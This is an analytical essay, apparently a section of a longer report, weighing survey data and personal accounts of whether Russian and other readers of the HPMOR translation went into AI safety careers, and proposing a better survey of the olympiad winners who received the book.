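The ages show how quickly the site's users change. The average respondent was consistently 27 from 2009 to 2014, and only a year older in 2016. If the same people had kept answering, the average would have risen by a year every year. *2022 Survey Results* describes LessWrong as probably a community that people "find and age out of". In 2023, 65 per cent of those who answered the question had never taken a LessWrong survey before.

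The LessWrong surveys can't be used to track anyone from discovering the site to choosing a career. Someone who arrived through HPMOR in 2011 may have stopped filling them in years ago, whether they became an AI safety researcher or lost interest within a month.

### How effective altruists first heard of the movement

Surveys of the EA movement ask people where they first heard about EA, and the answers have changed a lot since 2014. The table shows the most common answers.

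| Round | Most common ways of first hearing about EA |
|---|---|
| 2014 | LessWrong, friends, Giving What We Can (no shares given here) |
| 2019 | Personal contact 14%; LessWrong 9.6%; 80,000 Hours 9.6% |
| 2020 | Personal contact 16.3%; 80,000 Hours 12.8% |
| 2022 | Personal contact 22.6%; 80,000 Hours 13.5%; a book, article or blog post 13.1% |
| 2024 | Personal contact 17.9%; 80,000 Hours 15.8% |

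The figures for 2020 come from Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, and those for 2022 from *EA Survey 2022*, which also reports that LessWrong and Alexander's blog had become less common as first sources. LessWrong came first in 2014 partly because the organisers had posted the survey there and in relevant Facebook groups. One commenter on the results suggested treating it as a survey of effective altruists on LessWrong. Only 813 people counted as members of the movement in the main analysis.

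The 2020 survey did not list HPMOR as an answer. Most people who had come through the novel chose LessWrong and mentioned HPMOR in a comment box. If people did the same in 2019, the novel's share that year was below 9.6 per cent, not counting those who classed it as a book.

We cannot work out the exact share from the comments either. People who came to LessWrong through a Harry Potter story had more reason to leave a comment than people who simply came across the site, so the novel will look more important in the comments than it was among all LessWrong arrivals.

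LessWrong's decline in these surveys does not necessarily mean that fewer people reach AI safety through it. EA also includes people who work on global poverty and animal welfare, so growth in those areas would reduce LessWrong's share even if just as many people were coming through it. Readers can also go from HPMOR to LessWrong and on to AI safety without ever joining EA, in which case the EA surveys do not count them. Still, personal contacts and 80,000 Hours are better starting points for understanding how people enter the movement now than a novel that ended in 2015.

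### A survey of people with promising careers

Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy ran the survey that comes closest to covering AI safety workers. Its respondents were doing or considering longtermist work, which aims to improve the long-term future. Many worked on AI risk or planned to, but others were interested in preventing pandemics or building the EA community. According to Eli Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways*, Open Philanthropy invited 242 people whom it or its advisers knew and expected to do a lot of good. Rose reports that 217 replied, each receiving $200 for a questionnaire that typically took about three hours.

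Respondents described in their own words how they first came across EA or related ideas, including rationality and existential risk. Rose sorted their answers into categories, one of which was HPMOR. Somewhat larger percentages had come through LessWrong and through HPMOR than in the EA Survey of the same year.

Comparing the two groups is useful because if the novel had nothing to do with who ended up in longtermist work, we might expect it to be equally common among effective altruists in general. But the difference has other possible explanations. Longtermists are more likely than people who work on poverty to enjoy LessWrong, whether or not they have read HPMOR. Open Philanthropy's advisers included people who built rationality communities, and the advisers recommended people they knew. The survey also mostly missed people who had joined very recently. The median respondent first heard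 of the ideas in 2015, the year the novel ended, when HPMOR was probably near the height of its popularity.

The sample was also small. Four per cent of respondents had first heard of the ideas in a school or university class, but a commenter calculated that the true figure could be anywhere from about 2 to 8 per cent. The figures for other answers that only a handful of people gave, including HPMOR, are similarly uncertain.

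Rose's rule for sorting the answers shows how hard it is to credit the novel accurately. If a friend casually mentioned HPMOR to a respondent who loved it and ended up spending a lot of time on LessWrong, Rose credited HPMOR and not the friend. Rose reasoned that anyone could have played the friend's part, while "HPMOR has to be HPMOR". Rose admitted that this distinction might be a mistake, because the survey did not otherwise try to measure replaceability at this point. About 36 per cent of the respondents had met the ideas with some help from another person, roughly ten percentage points more than Rose listed under personal contact. A different rule could therefore have moved a fair number of people between categories.

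Another part of the survey asked what had most helped respondents to do good. Open Philanthropy listed 34 organisations, publications and meeting places, and Yudkowsky's works were among those that did best on several measures. This is good evidence that his writing mattered to people in the field, but respondents rated his work as a whole, and the Sequences may account for most of the effect. Rose also found that organisations and writing associated with the rationalist community tended to get more negative responses than the others, although some had a large positive effect overall.

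The respondents' answers also depended on how Open Philanthropy put the question. They first named the most important influences on their lives without a list, and later picked the three most important from the list of 34. In a sample of 50 respondents, about a fifth named one organisation, work or meeting place in the first part but ranked a different one above it in the second. Some had probably forgotten an influence until they saw it on the list. Others may have picked what they liked instead of what had helped them, which is harder to judge. Fans of a novel seem especially likely to do that.

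The survey supports Samin's plan on one point. Respondents had first heard of the ideas at about 20, on average, but thought that 16, about the age of many olympiad winners, would have been best for them. However, the respondents had welcomed the ideas and built careers on them, so they were likely to wish they had started earlier. Someone who met the ideas at 16 and disliked them would probably have given a different answer, but would not have been in the survey.

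### Who is missing from the answers

All these surveys mainly reached people who stayed in the community. Rose described the Open Philanthropy data as "primarily" about success stories, with very little about people who had begun to move towards longtermist work and then turned away. A reader who finished HPMOR, tried a LessWrong meetup and strongly disliked the people there would not appear in it. A reader who became interested in AI through the novel and took a job making AI systems more capable would also be missing, unless they had stayed in touch with the community. If there are many such readers, the surveys make the book look more useful to AI safety than it was.

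The surveys also miss people who would count in the book's favour. A Russian student might read the novel at hpmor.ru, go on to the translated Sequences and study machine learning in Moscow without ever opening an English-language forum. Open Philanthropy's advisers were unlikely to know such a person. The respondents were already close to the leading English-speaking institutions. According to Rose, 61 per cent had studied at one of fifteen top-ranked universities, and 39 per cent had a doctorate or were working on one.

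Even Russians who do take an English-language survey are hard to identify in the results. A respondent in London may have grown up in Saint Petersburg and read HPMOR in Russian, while one in Moscow may have read it in English. Sorting people by where they now live would put both in the wrong group. The only solution is to ask respondents which language they read it in, and to have enough of them for the answers to be meaningful. Fewer than 200 people gave their age in the 2022 LessWrong survey, so very few respondents had probably read any given translation.

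None of these surveys would show whether Samin's claim that HPMOR brought in nearly all the Russians in AI safety is true or badly exaggerated. The claim would be quite easy to check, since the group is probably small enough to ask nearly everyone in it.

### A survey that would do better

The organisers can already begin, because they can email the winners who received the novel. The timing is also good. Rose found that people usually came to the attention of Open Philanthropy's advisers two to four years after first hearing of EA or related ideas. The first winners received their sets in December 2022, so the oldest of them could now be starting work in the field.

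A short questionnaire would be enough, as long as it began with the student's life and only later came to the book. If the first question mentions HPMOR or AI safety, people will guess which answer the organisers want. The questions could run as follows:

1. What are you studying or working on, and what most influenced that choice? People should answer in their own words, without a list.
2. When did you first hear that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe, and where?
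3. Have you read HPMOR? If so, when, in which language, and how far did you get?
4. What have you done about AI risk since then, such as taking a course, joining a group, applying for a job or doing research? Each answer should have a date.
5. If you had never read the novel, would something else have led you to do the same?

The second and third questions would show whether readers found the novel before they first encountered AI risk. If they found it afterwards, HPMOR can't have introduced them to the subject, though it may still have made them care more. Answers to the last question can only be guesses, so they should get less weight than the dates. Open Philanthropy's survey also included questions about whether another event would have had a similar effect, which could serve as a model.

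The main difficulty would be getting enough replies. Only about one person in eight responded to the offer of a new book within a few days, and a questionnaire is less attractive. The organisers could pay people, as Open Philanthropy did, but $200 for each of 1,700 recipients would cost $340,000, many times as much as the giveaway. It would be more sensible to send everyone the short form and offer perhaps $50 to a random 200 of them, with repeated reminders, for at most $10,000. If nearly all of the 200 replied, their answers would give a fair estimate of how many recipients had read the book and gone on to learn about AI risk.

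Two hundred people are too few to estimate how many recipients work in AI safety, since such workers are likely to be rare. Even if 300 recipients replied and none worked in AI safety, the true share could still be as high as 1 per cent, by a standard rule that divides three by the number of replies. That would be 17 recipients in all, enough to make the giveaway a great success. To count them, the organisers would need to hear from almost everyone, or check the public careers of those who did not reply.

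Someone other than the organisers should run the survey and publish the number of people contacted along with the results. Recipients may hesitate to tell Samin that they never opened his gift. More seriously, Samin is a former political activist who thinks the Russian authorities would probably imprison him if he visited the country, so people in Russia might reasonably worry about sending him their opinions and details of their contacts abroad. For that reason, the researcher should also store names separately from answers.

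To show whether people who work on AI safety are unusually likely to have read HPMOR, a survey would have to compare them with similar people in other jobs. A survey of recipients alone would not do this. If 60 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other had read it, about 100 people in each group would be enough to detect the difference. Detecting a difference between 60 and 50 per cent would require nearly 400 in each, which may be more than the field can supply.

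It would be better still to survey readers before they open the book and again afterwards, because nobody would have to remember what they used to think. Researchers did something similar on a small scale at a Harvard Science Book Talk on 11 March 2026, where they asked the audience about AI risk before and after the event. The organisers of the giveaway could put a few questions about AI on the request form and repeat them a year after the books arrive. They are still giving sets to students, so they could start now.

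The easiest way to improve the data on readers of other translations would be to add a question to an existing survey. The organiser of the LessWrong census asked for comments on its draft in November 2025, and anyone could suggest asking which language people first read HPMOR in.

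## First-hand accounts of readers who went into AI safety

A first-hand account can cover the whole path from reading HPMOR to working in AI safety, which none of the surveys did. Very few public accounts connect a translation of the book with AI safety work, and most leave out something important, such as the language in which the person read it. The few that nearly cover that path are mostly from Russians. There is no known account from a Ukrainian, Israeli, Chinese or Czech reader.

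### Russian readers

The best-documented Russian case is Mikhail Samin, who organised the print edition. In an older online profile, Samin wrote that a startup he owned gave him enough income to focus on EA projects and had donated $30,000 to MIRI. He was organising translations at the time and considering a move into alignment research. By 2026, he had given more than $100,000 to EA causes and was running his two AI safety nonprofits. He therefore seems to have organised the print edition well before his present work. It is unclear when and in which language he first read HPMOR, or whether he was already worried about AI when he did.

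In January 2025, Samin described a second case, an IOI gold medallist who had contacted him a couple of days earlier and was working through ARENA, a course that trains people for technical AI safety work. He did not name the medallist. He mentioned the case right after writing that Russians had come into the field because of HPMOR, so he presumably thought the medallist was entering it for the same reason.

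The most detailed Russian account comes from EniScien, a LessWrong user from Russia who does not describe any AI safety work. EniScien hated reading, had programmed since the age of nine and expected to do it for a living. EniScien read HPMOR at 12, without trying to solve its riddles, and did not start the Sequences until 16. Reading those as translated e-books kept EniScien away from LessWrong, where people discuss Yudkowsky's ideas, for a long time.

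Until 2023, EniScien thought rationality was about truth, then decided it was about skills. The resulting posts and comments are mostly about training memory, visual thinking and reading speed. One mentions a post about what a layman should do about AI as an example of something that had not seemed important. Samin hoped to reach children who code and like clever things, but in this case the novel and the Sequences led mainly to an interest in thinking.

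EniScien's age may explain why the translations mattered. In a discussion on *Tapatakt's Shortform*, a LessWrong user's page of short posts, the volunteer who had translated the Sequences into Slovak warned that very few people, "possibly zero", can debate AI safety but have trouble reading English, with clever children as a possible exception. Someone else replied that even people with good English may prefer their own language when reading for pleasure, which is probably when they are most open to a new subject. A novel suits pleasure reading better than an essay does.

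Other Russian speakers are in or near the field, but it is unclear how they got there. Tapatakt has been translating the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* into Russian. Roman Malov, a physics graduate who hopes to become an AI safety researcher, links to a Russian-language digest of AI safety news. Roman Leventov directs Russian speakers to an AI safety network on Telegram. Until somebody asks them whether they read HPMOR, their cases are not evidence for or against the book's influence.

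### Germany, and an American comparison

Simon Skade, who lives in Germany, did alignment research from February 2022 to August 2025. He won $10,000 in a research contest, took part in the training programmes MLAB and SERI MATS, and then worked independently. He later spent eight months exploring AI governance and political advocacy.

It is unclear whether Skade has read HPMOR in German, in English or at all. In 2025, three years after he started alignment research, he posted about two of Yudkowsky's other works of fiction. The posts show that he likes Yudkowsky's stories, but he could have discovered the stories through his work, so the posts don't establish that his career began with HPMOR.

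Alex Turner, who works on alignment at Google DeepMind, gave a fuller account in English in a talk at Grinnell, his old college in Iowa, published as *Transcript: “You Should Read HPMOR”*. He advised the students to read the novel, as he would have advised himself in 2012. He admitted that this would sound silly and that they could get the intended benefits in other ways, but said he knew of no better one.

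Turner also says that the Sequences can seem opaque at first, and he thinks HPMOR may be the best way to make someone want to read them, because readers start to wonder what it would be like to think as clearly as Harry. He did not read regularly at the time but got "sucked in". His account gives a starting point, a motive and a next step, and none of the accounts from readers in other languages has all three.

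### Two medallists

One of the two IMO medallists who disagreed about Samin's plan said they got into AI safety "partially" because they read HPMOR ten years before, which would have been around 2015, when Yudkowsky finished it. This is the clearest first-hand statement from the audience Samin wanted to reach. But the medallist did not mention a country, a language or the other causes, so their account may have nothing to do with translation.

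"Partially" could mean a lot or a little. The novel may have given the medallist a first reason to care about the future, with a friend or a course supplying the rest, or it may have made AI more appealing to someone already curious about it. A short conversation with the medallist could probably settle this.

The second medallist saw no value in handing out the novel but gave no personal history to support that opinion, and it is unclear whether they had read the book. In another discussion, a commenter recalled someone arguing that better technical research was easy, since "we just have to recruit the IMO winners". The commenter objected that good research needs other things besides the level of intelligence a medal proves.

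The two medallists can both be right, because a book can change one gifted student's life and still be a poor choice to send to 1,700 of them. The second medallist's doubts would matter more if many medallists had read HPMOR and felt nothing, but such people have little reason to comment on a post about it.

### A reason to act

Samin would attribute cases like the first medallist's more to the will to act that HPMOR gives readers than to anything it teaches them about AI. In February 2025, Samin agreed with a commenter that most of the book's impact came from "a fun attraction to adjacent ideas" rather than from what it communicates. The commenter had compared HPMOR with *The China Syndrome*, a film about a nuclear power plant that may have influenced public attitudes without teaching anyone much physics.

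This fits a novel that barely touches on AI. It also makes the book's contribution harder to identify, because a reader may need both the motivation they get from HPMOR and the argument they get from another book. If asked later what brought them into AI safety, they will probably name the book they enjoyed more.

By contrast, Turner thinks readers envy Harry's clear thinking, and EniScien took up thinking as a set of skills to train. Someone can want to think better without feeling any duty to save the world, and may use that skill to write better software. Samin's explanation is more plausible for readers who already had strong moral ambitions, as he did when he organised protests and monitored elections.

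### Testing "approximately everyone"

In January 2025, Samin claimed that "approximately everyone" of Russian origin in AI safety had come through HPMOR. He wasn't sure how far the pattern extended because of a selection effect: Russian children who like mathematics or computer science are often the kind who would like HPMOR.

It is also unclear whom Samin was counting. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, comes from Riga, then part of the Soviet Union, and works mainly on AI safety and cybersecurity. According to Wikipedia's *Roman Yampolskiy*, he was directing a cybersecurity laboratory by 2012. This suggests that he came to AI safety through computer security, although he may have read the novel too. Samin may not have been thinking of a Latvian-American professor, and one exception would not refute "approximately everyone".

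Russians had other ways to learn about AI risk. In a planning document, EA Russia (2018), a group with five to seven committed organisers in Moscow and Saint Petersburg, reported that it had translated a career book by 80,000 Hours and had the email addresses of 2,000 people who had downloaded it. A cybersecurity billionaire had paid for a Russian translation of *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI, and written the foreword.

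In the same document, the organisers listed as an advantage for outreach that HPMOR was "quite popular among math-campers", the gifted students who attend mathematics camps. That popularity weakens the evidence for Samin's claim, because many Russian safety workers would have read the novel even if it had influenced nobody.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose Russia has 10,000 students who are good enough at mathematics or computing to work on AI safety, and 6,000 of them have read HPMOR. Suppose also that 50 of the 10,000 eventually work on AI safety, and 45 of those 50, or 90 per cent, have read the book. Even if the book had no effect, we would expect about 30 of the 50 to have read it.

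Of the 6,000 readers, 45 (0.75 per cent) went into AI safety, compared with five (0.125 per cent) of the 4,000 others, so readers were six times as likely to enter the field. But the two groups may have differed before anyone read the book. Suppose 2,000 of the students were fascinated by AI before they could have read HPMOR, and all 50 AI safety workers came from this group. Whether the book explains the difference then depends on how many of the 2,000 went on to read it.

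| Invented figures for the 2,000 keen students | If 1,800 read HPMOR | If 1,200 read HPMOR |
|---|---|---|
| Readers who entered AI safety | 45 of 1,800 (2.5%) | 45 of 1,200 (3.75%) |
| Non-readers who entered AI safety | 5 of 200 (2.5%) | 5 of 800 (about 0.6%) |

If 1,800 of them read the novel, it made no difference, because keen students entered the field at the same rate without it. The sixfold gap arose only because keen students were more likely to read it. If 1,200 read it, readers were six times as likely to enter the field as equally keen students who had not, which would be hard to explain unless the novel had some effect.

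To test the claim, someone would therefore need to find Russians who were interested in AI early but never read HPMOR, and see what they did next. Asking more safety workers whether they have read the book would not help much. The result would also be fragile, because the example has only five non-readers and the real number may be smaller.

The giveaway will make it harder to tell whether the book influenced someone's decision to work on AI safety. About 1,700 olympiad winners now have the printed books, so one who joins an AI safety team in 2030 will probably have owned a copy whether or not it influenced them. The most useful people to ask are those who entered the field before the giveaway began.

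### How far to trust the accounts

Personal accounts are most useful for establishing the order of events. EniScien remembers reading the novel at 12 and the Sequences at 16, and the dates on Skade's posts show that he posted them after he had begun his research. Personal accounts also reveal intermediate steps that no survey would list, such as an e-book that kept someone away from LessWrong.

Memory is less reliable on causes, so we should be cautious about anyone's account of why they changed their mind as a teenager. Even who worked together a few years ago is hard to establish. Samin denies any coordination with the team behind the 2019 grant, which is hard to reconcile with EA Russia's plan. The plan presents the IMO and EGMO giveaways alongside a larger one that would use thousands of copies from the Russian crowdfunding campaign. Perhaps Samin has forgotten some contact, or perhaps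 EA Russia was counting on books that he had not promised.

Samin is also likely to hear an unrepresentative set of stories. A medallist who loved HPMOR has more reason to write to the man who printed it than a Russian who came to AI safety through a university course does. His estimate may therefore be far too high even if he is reporting honestly on the people he knows. He also hears mostly from people who stayed in the field, because someone who left after six months is less likely to get in touch.

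Some people may hide the book's influence. According to the passage in *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, MIT students credit the novel when they talk to Scott Alexander in private, but in public they tell him it was something to do with their adviser. If Russian researchers are similarly embarrassed, public biographies will understate the book's role. The students may also be exaggerating in private, since Alexander is well known among fans of the book.

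Doubts can also be hard to admit. In *How I failed to form views on AI safety*, a mathematics graduate describes reading *Superintelligence* and *Human Compatible*, taking an introductory course, and still finding it difficult to voice an honest opinion and being afraid of concluding that AI risk did not matter. Someone under similar pressure might later leave such doubts out of their account of how they were convinced.

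Readers' accounts could be more useful if they included estimates of how much HPMOR changed their chances of going into AI safety. Skade once told an exceptional student to apply for the Atlas Fellowship because he guessed that it would raise the student's chance of working on alignment from 10 per cent to between 20 and 25. If he was right, about two out of twenty such students would go into alignment without the fellowship, and four or five would with it. All four or five might sincerely credit the fellowship, although two of them would have gone into alignment anyway. Skade did not know the student well, so his numbers are rough, but nobody has published even a rough estimate like this for HPMOR.

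It would also help to ask people sooner. In 2018 EA Russia planned to count how many people at a Moscow AI safety seminar, and at the summer programmes SPARC and ESPR, had been influenced by its book giveaways. There is no public record of the results. People at the seminar could also have described what brought them there while they still remembered it clearly.

### Readers who were not persuaded

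There is no known account by someone who read HPMOR in translation, considered the case for AI risk and rejected it. Such people almost certainly exist, given the size of the Russian readership. EniScien comes closest, but seems to have been more interested in other things than opposed to the argument.

In *Building AI Safely*, Ash Vardanian (2025) describes spending time around Russian rationalists without coming to share their fears. In 2018, when he was building fast software for machine learning, a representative of the Russian EA society interviewed him at a LessWrong meetup in Saint Petersburg. He was about to attend a summer school on AI safety in Prague, partly because it fitted in with another trip. He was not afraid that a strong AI would enslave everyone, and thought it pointless to discuss what a mind far more intelligent than ours might do. He worried more about states, religions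 and businesses using weaker AI to gain power.

When asked whether he had read *Superintelligence*, a nonfiction book, Vardanian answered that he hardly read any fiction, so he is unlikely to have come to the meetup through a 660,000-word Harry Potter story. He planned to keep working on AI itself rather than AI safety, and in 2025 he was still building AI infrastructure. An organiser counting attendees at the meetup or the summer school could easily have listed him as a Russian moving into AI safety.
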